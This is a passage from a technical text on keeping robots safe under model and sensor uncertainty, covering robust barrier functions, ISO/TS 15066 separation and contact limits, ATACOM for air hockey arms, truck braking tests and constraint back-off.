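The measurement-robust condition requires a value for ε, and if that value is too large, no command may satisfy the condition. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, propose a robust barrier function that does not need the bound to calculate a command. Their approach treats a wrong state as the cause of a wrong command. If the controller would choose u for the true state but chooses u + e for the estimated one, the error e can change dh/dt by at most |s| · ‖e‖. In its simplest form, their condition is

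dh/dt ≥ −λh + k₁|s| + k₂s²,

where the designer chooses the positive constants k₁ and k₂. If the command error never exceeds k₁, the robot stays in its safe set. If the error can be as large as E > k₁, h can fall below zero by at most

(E − k₁)²/(4k₂λ).

Suppose the filter controls the robot's speed directly, λ is 5 per second, and k₁ and k₂ are both 0.1 in units of metres and seconds. The permitted speed is then 5d̂ − 0.2 m/s, so the robot stops when its sensor reads 4 cm. A position error of 2 cm changes the command by 0.1 m/s, which equals k₁, and the robot stays safe. An error of 6 cm changes the command by 0.3 m/s, and the formula then allows the robot to go 2 cm past the wall, which is how far it would go if the sensor always read 6 cm too high.

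The designer can run this filter without knowing the sensor's error, but needs a bound on that error to tell whether the robot will stay in its original safe set. Under the theorem, an unexpectedly large error leads to a limited violation, whereas the older measurement-robust method provides no guarantee once the error exceeds its assumed bound.

Nanayakkara and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. In one test, a robot followed a winding path that extended beyond a corridor, using a state estimate that placed it further inside the corridor than it was. An ordinary barrier filter let the robot leave the corridor even with the error setting at 0.1. With suitable values of k₁ and k₂, the method kept the robot inside at a setting of 0.25. But when both constants were 2 and the error setting was only 0.1, the robot stayed near the center and barely followed its path.

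Raising the constants does not always improve safety. Very large constants make the command change sharply when the estimate changes slightly, which increases the command error that the constants are meant to cover. They may also require more force than the motors can deliver. Any ordinary barrier function can satisfy the robust condition if the command has no limits, but real robots always have such limits.

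*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025) presents a controller that adjusts the constants while the robot runs. The controller samples possible true states around the current estimate and calculates how much its command would vary between them. It then chooses the constants that minimize the predicted expansion of the safe set. Daş and colleagues tested it on a real tracked robot that navigated among obstacles using a camera and inertial sensors, and reported better overall performance than existing robust filters. The adjustment requires an estimate of the current error bound, which the navigation system can often provide.

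### The protective separation distance

Industrial safety standards combine reaction time, stopping distance and sensor error into a single margin between a robot and a person. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, defines the protective separation distance as

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

ISO 10218-2:2025, the current international safety standard for industrial robot applications, incorporates the specification's requirements for collaborative work. These include speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot must stop before a person comes too close. (Separate requirements limit the force of permitted contact.)

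The table applies the formula to the braking robot, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.5 seconds. When the system does not measure a person's speed, the specification assumes the person walks toward the robot at 1.6 m/s. The values for C, Z_d and Z_r are illustrative.

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Person's movement while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 m |
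| S_r | Robot's movement during its reaction time | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | Robot's stopping distance | 0.25 m |
| C | How far a body part can enter the monitored area before the sensor detects it | 0.10 m |
| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's measured position | 0.05 m |
| Z_r | Uncertainty in the robot's position | 0.02 m |
| S_p | Protective separation distance | 1.48 m |

The robot has to begin stopping when the person is 1.48 m away. If the person is standing still, the robot stops after 0.35 m and leaves a gap of 1.13 m. Most of the 1.48 m allows for the person's possible movement.

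Latency therefore increases the required distance more near a person than near a wall. Another 100 ms of reaction time adds 10 cm for the robot's movement and 16 cm for the person's, a total of 26 cm. Weaker brakes have a similar effect because the person keeps walking while the robot stops. If braking falls from 2 to 1.6 m/s², the required distance also grows by 26 cm, compared with about 6 cm in front of a wall.

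Slowing down reduces several terms in the required separation. At 0.5 m/s, the braking robot needs only 0.84 m. A robot that can slow down may therefore keep working at a distance where a faster one would have to stop.

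## Uncertain contact, friction and stiffness

A position error of 1 mm changes an arm's clearance by 1 mm in open space, but it changes the contact force when the arm is pressing on something hard. The force is roughly F = kx, where k is the surface's stiffness and x is the distance the arm presses it in. At a stiffness of 30,000 N/m, each extra millimetre adds 30 N.

Suppose an arm should press on such a surface with 20 N and must never exceed 40 N. It has to travel 0.67 mm past first contact. If the surface is 1 mm closer than the model assumes, the force is 50 N. If it is 1 mm further away, the arm doesn't touch it. A position error with a standard deviation of 1 mm becomes a force error with a standard deviation of 30 N, so a margin of two standard deviations would be 60 N, which is more than the 40 N limit.

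A softer arm reduces the problem. If the arm's controller yields like a spring of 2,000 N/m, the combined stiffness of the arm and surface is 1,875 N/m, and an extra millimetre adds only 1.9 N of force. But a soft arm is less accurate in open space, where an unmodeled load of 5 N would shift it by 2.5 mm.

### Impacts

A moving robot can exceed a force limit before its controller responds. In a simple model, a mass m hits a spring of stiffness k at speed v, and the force peaks when the spring has absorbed all the kinetic energy. Setting ½mv² equal to F²/2k gives

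F = v√(km).

With v = 0.5 m/s, k = 75,000 N/m and m = 0.6 kg, the peak force is about 106 N. Doubling the stiffness raises it to 150 N. An error in stiffness therefore matters less in an impact than in steady pressing, where doubling k doubles the force. An error in speed changes the peak force proportionally.

In this example, the force peaks 4.4 ms after contact. A controller that issues 50 commands per second may not send its next command until 20 ms after contact, so it cannot limit the peak by reacting, and the robot has to limit its speed before it touches anything. Sudden contact also disturbs the rest of the robot. For example, foot strikes probably contributed to the H1's joint-velocity violations.

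### Position limits in place of force limits

Many robots cannot measure force where contact occurs, so designers often limit position instead. If the contact stiffness is k, the arm can travel at most F_max/k past first contact before the force exceeds F_max. For a limit of 30 N and a stiffness of 30,000 N/m, that distance is 1 mm. The force can still exceed the limit if the real surface is stiffer or closer than the model assumes. At 60,000 N/m, the same 1 mm of travel produces 60 N.

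Luo, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation*, used a position limit when training two UR5e arms to lift an industrial component together by its handles. Pulling or squeezing too hard only made the component slip in simulation, but on real arms it could break something. So they ended a training episode whenever the distance between the grippers differed from its initial value by more than 2 cm. This kept the force at the grippers below 30 N in simulation.

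The simulated gripper lacked a coupler that the real one has, so Luo and colleagues concluded that policies that worked in simulation might still squeeze too hard on the real arms. They trained the existing policies for another 200,000 steps with limits of 1.5 and 1 cm.

Luo and colleagues then ran two retrained policies on the real arms, one trained with full information about both arms and one in which each arm estimated the other's actions. Both lifted the component in about 24 seconds without visibly squeezing or tearing it. The researchers measured the component's height during the lift but report no force readings from the real arms, so it is unclear how much force the policies used. They also report no hardware run with the original 2 cm limit, so the test does not establish whether the stricter limits were necessary.

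The force allowed by a stricter displacement limit also depends on stiffness. If 2 cm of displacement produces 30 N in simulation and force is proportional to displacement, 1 cm produces 15 N. If the real arms and component are three times as stiff, 1 cm produces 45 N.

### A mallet on an air hockey table

Air hockey requires a robot to stay in contact with a surface while moving fast. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) trained a seven-joint KUKA arm to hit a puck with a mallet that slides across the table. Their constraints set lower and upper bounds on the mallet's height, keep the mallet away from the table's edges, and limit the positions of the joints and the rest of the arm, but none of them limits force.

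Their method, ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold), differs from a safety filter, which corrects a command that the policy has already chosen. ATACOM changes what the policy's actions mean, so that every action is safe in the model:

1. For each constraint h(x) ≥ 0, it adds a slack variable w that must equal h. The combinations of state and slack that satisfy h(x) − w = 0 form a surface called the constraint manifold.
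2. It makes the slack harder to change as it runs out. The rate of change is multiplied by a function α(w) that is zero when w is zero.
3. It translates the policy's action into motion along the manifold, in a direction tangent to it.
4. If the state has left the manifold, it adds a correction that pulls the state back.

If a robot directly controls its speed toward a wall, a full-strength action produces a fraction α/√(1 + α²) of full speed. When α = 10w, where w is the distance to the wall in metres, the robot can approach at 71 percent of full speed from 10 cm away, but at only 10 percent from 1 cm away.

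This guarantee assumes that the direction of motion changes continuously, but a computer holds each command for a short time. Suppose a point should follow a circle with a radius of 1 m at 1 m/s. At 50 commands per second, the first command moves it 2 cm along the tangent, which leaves it 0.2 mm outside the circle. Without correction, it is 1 cm outside after one second. At 1,000 commands per second, it drifts only 0.5 mm in the same time. Drift also occurs on a flat table because the arm's joints rotate, so joint velocities that initially move the mallet horizontally soon start to raise or lower it.

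*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) describes the correction in step 4 as necessary for this reason, but the correction responds only to an error that already exists. ATACOM's developers acknowledge in Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) that the violation cannot be exactly zero, although faster control can make it arbitrarily small. They were writing about a simulated arm whose mallet had to stay exactly on the table's surface, so any drift up or down was a violation. Separate upper and lower bounds leave some room for drift.

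In a later simulation with such bounds, Liu and colleagues found violations in 0.1 percent of episodes, which they attribute mainly to tracking error and the 50 Hz control rate. Violations became more common when ATACOM's model overstated the joints' maximum speed, because the controller then reduced the commands to the real limit and the arm no longer followed the safe direction. Understating the maximum speed generally reduced violations, but the arm hit the puck more slowly and scored less often.

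On the real arm, the policy's success rate fell from 87 to 12 percent. Liu and colleagues continued training on the robot for 3,000 episodes, which took about 24 hours and raised the success rate to 71 percent. The largest constraint violation during the evaluations was "close to zero". The constraints held even when the policy usually missed, perhaps because the height constraint depends mainly on the arm's geometry, which is easier to model than the motion of the mallet and puck. Scoring requires predicting that motion accurately. The result concerns position limits, so it doesn't show how hard the mallet pressed on the table.

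### Building softness into the robot

Some of the same researchers organized a competition in 2023 that used the same kind of arm. The rules required the mallet to stay within 2 cm of the table's height (Liu, Günster and colleagues, *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge*, 2024). *Bridging the gap between Learning-to-plan, Motion Primitives and Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same tolerance to make exploration easier for some of the methods it compares.

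Two centimetres is a large tolerance for contact with a hard surface. A rigid mallet commanded to a point 2 cm below a surface with a stiffness of 30,000 N/m could press on it with 600 N. The real arms avoid such forces mechanically. *Efficient and Reactive Planning for High Speed Robot Air Hockey* (2021) describes a mallet attached to a 10 N gas spring, which limits the force when the arm is too low. A joint lets the mallet tilt to stay flat on the table. For the competition, the organizers also used a mallet with a foam core that can compress a couple of centimetres.

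However, the soft joint could let the mallet flip over if the arm lifted it. The organizers added a safety layer that checked each command and adjusted it to keep the mallet at table height. This corrected small errors but not large ones or fast vertical motion. The real system also had a delay of about 40 ms that the competitors' controllers had not been trained for. At a vertical speed of 0.25 m/s, the mallet moves 1 cm in that time, which is half the tolerance. The top three teams' controllers played two full games on the real arms, with some mallet flips, and all performed considerably worse than in simulation.

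### Moving away from a constraint

The original ATACOM slows motion away from a boundary as well as toward it. In the wall example, a robot 1 cm from the wall could retreat at only 10 percent of full speed. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by calculating whether an action would bring the robot closer to each constraint and ignoring those the robot would move away from.

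In simulated air hockey with the seven-joint arm, the new version learned faster, hit the puck harder and scored more often. Across all tasks, violations were generally similar to or lower than the original method's, except early in training. However, Magliano and colleagues warn that the faster motion may cause small violations, because ATACOM's model leaves out the motor torques and the low-level controller. They did not test the new version on a real arm.

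They also trained policies without constraints on simpler simulated tasks. For a drone and for a three-joint air hockey arm controlled by acceleration, these policies performed better but still violated the constraints at the end of training, so at least one constraint was probably active in each task.

### Friction under feet and wheels

Friction limits how hard a robot can push sideways against the ground. In the standard Coulomb model, a foot or wheel grips as long as

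F_horizontal ≤ μN,

where N is the force pressing it onto the ground and μ is now the coefficient of friction. A foot that presses down with 500 N on a floor with μ = 0.6 can push sideways with up to 300 N. If the floor is wet and μ falls to 0.4, the foot slips at 200 N.

The braking robot needs a friction coefficient μ of at least 0.2 to slow at 2 m/s² on a level floor. With μ = 0.15, it can slow at no more than 1.47 m/s² and needs 34 cm to stop from 1 m/s. If it starts braking 25 cm from the wall, it hits at 0.51 m/s. Braking harder does not help, because the wheels lock and sliding friction is usually lower. On an incline, resisting gravity uses part of the available friction, so a wheeled robot can slip under commands that are safe on level ground.

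A robot cannot easily measure how much friction it has left. A step without slipping shows only that the available friction was at least as large as the force the foot used. Designers can plan with a lower friction coefficient than they expect, but this makes the robot slower. The highest speed on a level curve of radius r is √(μgr), so planning for μ = 0.4 instead of 0.6 reduces it by 18 percent.

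Simplified equations can also remove margin. The friction limit is the same in every horizontal direction, so it forms a cone, but many controllers approximate it with a four-sided pyramid to keep the constraints linear. If the limit is 300 N, a pyramid that allows 300 N forward and 300 N sideways also allows a diagonal push of 424 N, which would make the foot slip. Limiting the forward and sideways forces to 212 N each prevents this, but leaves 29 percent of the available friction unused when the robot pushes straight ahead.

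### Force and pressure limits for contact with people

ISO/TS 15066 defines the protective separation distance and also sets contact limits for robots that may touch people during normal work. The limits differ by body region and are meant to keep contact at or below the onset of pain. They are lower for sustained contact, such as a hand trapped against a table, than for a brief impact after which the person can move away.

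The specification also models each body region as a mass on a spring. The mass in the impact formula then becomes

m = 1/(1/m_person + 1/m_robot).

The table lists the force limits for four regions and the peak force when a robot with an effective mass of 5 kg hits each region at 0.5 m/s.

| Body region | Sustained limit | Impact limit | Stiffness | Mass | Peak force at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
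| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 75,000 N/m | 0.6 kg | 100 N |
| Lower arm | 160 N | 320 N | 40,000 N/m | 2 kg | 120 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25,000 N/m | 40 kg | 167 N |
| Thigh | 220 N | 440 N | 50,000 N/m | 75 kg | 242 N |

All four impacts are within their limits. For the face, the specification allows 65 N of sustained contact but gives no permitted value for an impact.

A robot can meet a force limit and still exceed the pressure limit. The pressure limit for a brief impact on the back of the hand is about 400 N/cm². A 100 N impact produces 100 N/cm² when spread over 1 cm², but 500 N/cm² when an edge touches only 0.2 cm². Rounded edges reduce the pressure, and padding reduces both pressure and force. A pad with a stiffness of 25,000 N/m would halve the peak force on the hand, provided the pad did not compress completely.

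The margin for error is much smaller when a hand is trapped. At 75,000 N/m, the force reaches the 140 N limit after 1.9 mm of compression. An arm that moves at 0.1 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 1 mm to stop, which produces 75 N. If it takes 10 ms to detect the contact, the arm travels another millimetre and the force exceeds the limit at 150 N.

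## Barrier functions tightened against model error

A boundary-seeking policy keeps pushing against its safety filter, so the robot spends much of its time near h = 0, where even a small error can cause a violation. In the earlier example, the filter limited the robot's speed toward a wall to λd at distance d, with λ = 5 per second, and a robot that moved 5 cm/s faster than commanded ended up 1 cm past the line. The same error does no harm 20 cm from the wall if the policy drives at 0.5 m/s, because the limit there is 1 m/s.

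Robust barrier functions prevent or limit this leak by making the barrier condition stricter. The many versions differ mainly in what they assume about the model error.

### Moving the boundary or adding an error term

One way to tighten the condition is to shrink the safe set. The designer replaces h with h − m, where m is a margin, and the filter enforces

dh/dt ≥ −λ(h − m).

The other way keeps h and adds an error term σ:

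dh/dt ≥ −λh + σ.

If σ is constant and equals λm, the two conditions are identical. For the robot above, a 1 cm margin and a 5 cm/s error term each limit the speed to 5d − 0.05 m/s, which exactly cancels the leak.

The shifted boundary and the error term stop being interchangeable if λ changes. If the designer doubles λ to 10 per second, the shifted boundary still reserves 1 cm, but the same error term reserves only 0.5 cm. Unlike a constant shift, an error term can also vary with the robot's state. If the braking robot's deceleration can be wrong by up to 0.4 m/s², dh/dt can be wrong by up to 0.4v/a. With a = 2 m/s² and λ = 10 per second, this is equivalent to a margin of 2 cm at 1 m/s but only 1 cm at 0.5 m/s.

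### The worst-case bound

The oldest approach assumes that the error in the state's rate of change never exceeds a known size p. The filter then subtracts the most harm such an error could do:

dh/dt ≥ −λh + ‖∇h‖p,

where ‖∇h‖ is the steepest rate at which h changes with the state. If the bound is correct and the motors can always carry out the command, the robot never leaves its safe set.

In *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty*, Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2023) trace this version to a 2018 paper by Jankovic and test it on a simulated inverted pendulum. The pendulum has to stay near upright while an unknown horizontal force of up to 2 N pushes on it. It stayed within its safe set with the correct bound and left the set with half that bound. With twice the correct bound, it stayed inside but used less of the set.

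The filter is also designed as if the worst error were always present and always pointed toward the boundary. A robot whose errors are usually small must therefore keep a margin sized for the largest one at all times.

### Input-to-state safety and its tunable form

Input-to-state safety (ISSf), the kind of guarantee behind the leak bound, allows a limited violation. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, build on a condition that Kolathaya and Ames published in 2018:

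dh/dt ≥ −λh + s²/ε.

Here s is again the sensitivity of dh/dt to the command, and ε is a positive constant that the designer chooses. A smaller ε gives more protection. (The k₂s² term in the condition of Nanayakkara and colleagues has the same form.)

Suppose an unknown error of at most δ is added to the command. It can lower dh/dt by up to |s|δ, so on the real robot

dh/dt ≥ −λh + s²/ε − |s|δ.

The last two terms are at their lowest when |s| = εδ/2, where they add up to −εδ²/4. Therefore h can never fall below

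h* = −εδ²/(4λ).

The derivation assumes that the error affects the robot in the same way a command does. This is true of a weak brake, but not of a sideways slip that no wheel command can correct.

Alan and colleagues show the drawback of a small ε in a two-variable example with λ = 1 and a disturbance that swings between −3 and 3. With ε = 1, h could fall to −2.25, and the simulated system left its safe set. Reducing ε to 0.1 raised that limit to −0.225, and the system stayed inside. But the stronger protection also acts when there is no disturbance. The original controller then settles at h = 1, whereas with ε = 0.1 it settles at h = 11, far from where its designer wanted it.

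Their tunable version reduces this cost by letting ε grow with h, for example as

ε(h) = ε₀e^(bh), with b ≥ 0.

The protection is then strongest near the boundary and weakens further inside the safe set. With b = 0.4 per metre, the added term is 7.4 times weaker 5 m inside than at the boundary. The guarantee still holds if ε never decreases as h grows. The limit h* is now the solution of h* = −ε(h*)δ²/(4λ). It moves closer to zero as b increases, because ε becomes very small once h is negative.

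### Tests on a full-size truck

In *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) tested the tunable version on a heavy truck without a trailer. The truck had to keep a safe distance from a vehicle that braked hard from 16 m/s. Their barrier function was the actual distance minus a required distance that depended on both speeds. The required distance was 21.5 m when both vehicles were driving at 16 m/s and 2 m when both had stopped.

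To make the runs comparable, the researchers recorded one braking maneuver and sent the same recording to the truck each time. A violation therefore meant that the truck was too close to the recorded vehicle.

An ordinary barrier filter kept the truck safe in simulation but failed consistently on the road. The truck's brakes and engine responded late, so its acceleration differed from the command by up to about 4 m/s². Alan and colleagues treated this difference as a disturbance and assumed it would not exceed 4.5 m/s². When they added the measured disturbance to their simulation, the ordinary filter failed there too.

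They then tried nine settings of the robust filter, with three runs each and the barrier constant λ fixed at 0.1 per second. The last column of the table shows how much the truck's distance behind the leader exceeded its 25 m target before braking.

| ε₀ (s³/m) | b (1/m) | Guaranteed lowest h | Measured lowest h | Extra following distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.50 m | 22.09 m | 25.43 m |
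| 3 | 0 | −151.88 m | 2.99 m | 6.19 m |
| 4 | 0 | −202.50 m | 1.02 m | 4.69 m |
| 5 | 0 | −253.13 m | −0.45 m | 3.54 m |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.38 m | 0.35 m | 4.70 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.80 m | −1.27 m | 2.22 m |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −7.01 m | 0.78 m | 4.34 m |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | −5.64 m | −1.03 m | 2.22 m |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | −7.59 m | −0.86 m | 3.07 m |

Five of the nine settings kept the truck at or beyond its required distance. The largest shortfall was 1.27 m. Because the required distance was never less than 2 m, the truck still stayed at least 0.73 m from the recorded vehicle.

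The guarantee poorly predicted which settings would work. The setting with the best guarantee, −3.80 m, had the largest violation, while a setting with a guarantee of −202.50 m had none. The extra following distance was a much better predictor, since every setting that added at least 4.34 m succeeded and every setting that added 3.54 m or less failed. This suggests that the robust filter worked mainly by making the truck follow from further back before the braking began.

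The filter may not have caused all of that distance. With ε₀ = 0.5 and b = 0.4, the filter's equations give a steady following distance of 27.0 m, which is 2.0 m over the target, but the truck's actual distance was 4.7 m over. An effect that the model leaves out, such as an error in engine torque, could account for the other 2.7 m.

The guarantees were so loose partly because they allow for the largest error lasting indefinitely. With λ = 0.1 per second, h takes tens of seconds to approach its theoretical limit, but the truck's braking lagged for only a few seconds. The error was also mostly a delay, so combining this filter with the delay prediction described earlier would probably have left a smaller disturbance to protect against.

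### Errors that grow with the command

A fixed bound δ is a poor fit for errors that grow with the command. Brakes that deliver 20 percent less than commanded fall short by 0.4 m/s² at full strength but by only 0.04 m/s² in light braking. Buch, Liao and Seiler (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties*, instead assume that the motors deliver between α and β times the command. If the command is one-dimensional, these two limits form a wedge, or sector, on a graph of delivered against commanded force.

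After rescaling the command by the average of α and β, the error is at most θ‖u‖, where

θ = (β − α)/(β + α).

The barrier condition becomes

dh/dt ≥ −λh + θ‖s‖‖u‖,

with dh/dt and the sensitivity s calculated from the rescaled model. Because the command's own size now appears in the constraint, the optimization is no longer a quadratic program. Buch and colleagues turn it into a second-order cone program, which standard software can also solve while the robot runs.

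In simulation, a car driving at 28 m/s had to steer around an obstacle with a safety radius of 3 m. With the worst steering error allowed by θ = 0.5, the ordinary filter let the car cut slightly inside that radius, while the robust filter kept it outside. Even with no steering error, the car under the robust filter passed the obstacle at a greater distance as θ rose from 0.2 to 0.8.

The sector assumption would not have fitted the truck's delayed brakes, because it covers errors that depend only on the current command. A brake that has not yet engaged produces no force, however strong the command, and no sector with α above zero includes that case.

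### When the motors cannot deliver the extra force

To guarantee a certain force from a motor that might be weak, the filter has to command a larger force. When a single command has to overcome the error, it must be 1/(1 − θ) times as large, which is 1.25 times for θ = 0.2, twice for θ = 0.5 and five times for θ = 0.8. Buch and colleagues assume that the motors are strong enough for this, and they put no limit on the steering angle in their simulation.

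A limit on the braking robot's command can make the filter's problem infeasible. Suppose the brakes deliver between 80 and 120 percent of the command, so θ is 0.2, and the filter uses the original barrier function h = d − v²/2a with a = 2 m/s². At h = 0, the robust condition requires a command of at least 2.5 m/s², but the brakes accept at most 2 m/s², so no allowed command satisfies the condition.

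The filter does not brake early enough to avoid this situation. With λ = 10 per second and a policy that keeps driving at 1 m/s, it starts to brake at 35 cm, as before. If the brakes deliver only 80 percent, the required command exceeds 2 m/s² once the robot has slowed to about 0.8 m/s. From then on the robot brakes as hard as it can, and it hits the wall at about 0.28 m/s. With the ordinary filter, it would have hit at about 0.35 m/s, so the added term helped only a little.

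The repair is to rebuild the safe set around the weakest brakes that the designer expects:

h = d − v²/(2 · 1.6).

On this new boundary, the robot needs a real deceleration of 1.6 m/s². A full command of 2 m/s² provides that even at 80 percent strength, so the robust condition can always be met. However, a robot moving at 1 m/s must start full braking at least 31.25 cm from the wall instead of 25 cm. Adding an error term makes the filter use its available force more cautiously, but the safe set must also leave enough distance to stop with the force actually available.

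### One formula for too little and too much protection

The worst-case, ISSf and sector conditions all have the form dh/dt ≥ −λh + σ and differ only in σ. The measurement-robust and sampled-data conditions from the section on latency also have this form. In 2023, Alan and colleagues used this common form to define a parameterized barrier function, h − h*, whose parameter h* gives the robot's real boundary.

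Let e be the most that the real dh/dt can fall below its predicted value. If

σ − e ≥ λh*

whenever h = h*, then h cannot fall through the level h*, and a robot that starts above it stays above it. If σ is smaller than e, h* is negative and gives the largest possible violation. If σ is larger than e, h* is positive and gives the part of the safe set that the robot can no longer use.

For the pendulum, h is 1 upright at rest and 0 on an ellipse of angles and angular velocities. With half the correct bound, the formula gives h* ≈ −0.67, so the pendulum could reach states up to 29 percent further out than the ellipse. With twice the correct bound, h* is about 0.34, and the pendulum must stay within an ellipse 19 percent smaller in every direction.

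The formula can also tighten the ISSf guarantee, which assumes the least favorable sensitivity s even if the robot never reaches that value. For the truck, s has a magnitude of at least 1.1 seconds whenever the truck drives no slower than the vehicle ahead. With ε₀ = 0.5 and b = 0.4, using 1.1 seconds raises the guaranteed minimum from −4.38 m to about −1.7 m. Since the required distance is at least 2 m, the tighter guarantee rules out a collision that the original allowed, provided the 4.5 m/s² bound holds and the brakes can deliver the commands.

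### Estimating the error while the robot runs

A robot can avoid protecting itself against errors that are not there by measuring the current one. Das and Burdick (2024), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions using Uncertainty Estimation with Application to Mobile Robots*, compare the robot's measured motion with the motion its model predicts. Their estimate Δ̂ follows the real error Δ according to

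dΔ̂/dt = r(Δ − Δ̂),

where the designer chooses the rate r. The filter includes Δ̂ in its prediction of dh/dt and has to cover only the part that the estimate misses. If the real error changes no faster than δ_L per second, that part shrinks to at most δ_L/r once the estimator has settled, apart from sensor noise. A faster estimator leaves less uncertainty but also amplifies the noise.

Das and Burdick tested the method on a tracked robot on a surface inclined at 25°. The robot slipped unevenly when only one of its tracks was on a patch of high-friction carpet. The filter ran 50 times per second and used a simple model without slip. It had to keep the robot away from an edge while the ordinary controller steered toward a goal along a path that would violate this limit. The robot left its safe set with an ordinary barrier filter but stayed inside it with the estimator.

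Part of the slip was sideways, which the robot's two commands, forward speed and turning rate, cannot cancel directly. The filter can still allow for it, because steering or slowing down can offset the slip's effect on h.

Das and Burdick assumed an error of at most 1.5 that changed by at most 0.5 per second, and they used r = 4 per second and λ = 1 per second. A worst-case filter with the same error bound would have treated the edge as 1.5 m closer. With the estimator, and ignoring sensor noise, the added terms come to about 0.2, so the filter treated the edge as only 20 cm closer. The correction for the estimated slip is added to this.

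The published comparison covers one path on one slope and omits how far the ordinary filter let the robot go, so it demonstrates the method without measuring its reliability. In 2026, Muraccioli and colleagues applied a similar idea to the H1 humanoid using a disturbance observer, but some joint-velocity violations remained.

An estimator also has to account for where errors can enter. In a simulation of a motor driving a load through a spring, Das and Burdick compared their filter with an older robust filter that allowed only for errors at the motor. Errors on the load's side of the spring pushed the system out of its safe set under the older filter but not under theirs.

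### The objection to assumed bounds

Each of these guarantees depends on an assumed number, such as p, δ, θ or δ_L. Critics can fairly object that this moves the problem without solving it, because a designer who did not know how wrong the model was must now state a limit on its error. Das and Burdick took the bounds for their spring simulation from many simulated scenarios, so the bounds would miss any effect that those scenarios left out. The truck's bound came from road tests, but those tests used controllers that braked differently from the robust one. A controller that changes its command more abruptly can cause a larger error with the same slow brakes.

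The objection is stronger for a boundary-seeking policy. If the designer trains the policy with the filter active, the selection effect described earlier can also favor behavior that exploits errors in the filter's model. The errors in operation may then be larger than those in the data used to set the bound.

Defenders of ISSf reply that a wrong bound does not remove all protection, because the possible violation grows gradually with the error, as it does in Nanayakkara and colleagues' method. In the pendulum example, an error twice as large as assumed extends the reachable region by 29 percent. But the designer can't calculate the violation without knowing the true error, and even a small violation can injure someone if the limit is a person's hand.

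Online estimation can follow a model error whose size nobody predicted, but its accuracy depends on how quickly the error changes. With an estimator rate of r = 4 per second, the estimate still lacks 37 percent of a sudden change after a quarter of a second. The error can change much faster than that when a track slides off a carpet patch or a foot strikes the ground.

The truck experiments suggest using the theory to organize tests. Alan and colleagues used it to decide which quantity to measure and which two parameters to adjust, then found settings that worked through road tests. They could not have found those settings from the theoretical limits alone, which differed from the measured values by between 2.5 and more than 250 metres. The weakness of this approach is the small number of tests. Three runs of one recorded braking maneuver are little evidence of how the settings would perform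 on a wet road, with a loaded trailer or with worn brakes. Designers who want to state how often a bound will fail have to estimate it from a larger set of recorded errors, which is also how some planners choose their margins.

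## Constraint back-off and how its size is chosen

Constraint back-off replaces a limit with a stricter one during planning or training, so that the real limit still holds when errors occur. It acts earlier than a robust barrier function, which corrects commands while the robot runs. The idea comes from process control. A chemical plant often runs most profitably at a limit, such as the highest safe reactor temperature, but a small disturbance can then push it past that limit. Engineers therefore set the operating point inside the limit and call the distance between the two the back-off.

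Because back-off costs money, process engineers have treated it as an economic question. *Selection of process control structure based on linear dynamic economics* (Narraway and Perkins, 1993) presents a method for choosing on economic grounds which variables a plant should measure and which it should adjust. *Self-Optimizing Steady-State Back-Off Approach for Control Structure Selection* (Bottari, Marchetti and Marchetti) describes the back-off approach to this choice as minimizing the economic loss from backing away from active constraints. A plant that holds its temperature more steadily can run closer to the limit, and the money this saves can cover the cost of better control.

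Process engineers usually write a constraint as g(x) ≤ 0, where g is the negative of h. Back-off replaces this with

g(x) + b ≤ 0, with b ≥ 0,

which is the same as requiring h(x) ≥ b, a safety margin of b. The stricter gripper limits that Luo and colleagues used were back-offs chosen by hand.

### One step and a whole run

Suppose a robot drives alongside a wall, and its deviation from the planned distance to the wall is normally distributed with a standard deviation σ of 2 cm. The designer sets a chance constraint, which requires the limit to hold with at least a stated probability, here 99 percent. For a single step, the back-off must be 2.33σ, or 4.7 cm.

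The risk of a violation grows with the number of steps. Over 12 steps with independent errors, a back-off of 4.7 cm keeps the robot within the limit with a probability of only 0.99¹², or 89 percent. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. The designer can therefore keep the total risk to at most 1 percent by allowing each step a violation probability of 0.01/12, which requires a back-off of 3.14σ, or 6.3 cm. For the same total risk, a one-minute drive at 50 steps per second has 3,000 steps and requires 4.5σ, or 9 cm.

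Correlated errors require a smaller back-off than independent ones. If the error is the same at every step, a back-off of 4.7 cm is enough for a drive of any length. Most real errors are partly correlated, so designers usually need simulation to find the right back-off.

### Training, simulating and adjusting

Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, build this search into reinforcement learning. They require all constraints to hold at every step of a run with a probability of at least 1 − α. Their algorithm works as follows:

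1. It trains a policy without back-off.
2. It simulates many runs with this policy. For each constraint and step, the initial back-off is the difference between a high quantile of g and its average.
3. It multiplies these back-offs by one factor per constraint and trains a new policy, with a penalty whenever g + b is positive.
4. It simulates the new policy, counts the runs that satisfy every constraint at every step, and calculates a lower confidence bound on the true probability.
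5. It chooses new factors that should bring this bound closer to 1 − α, then returns to step 3.

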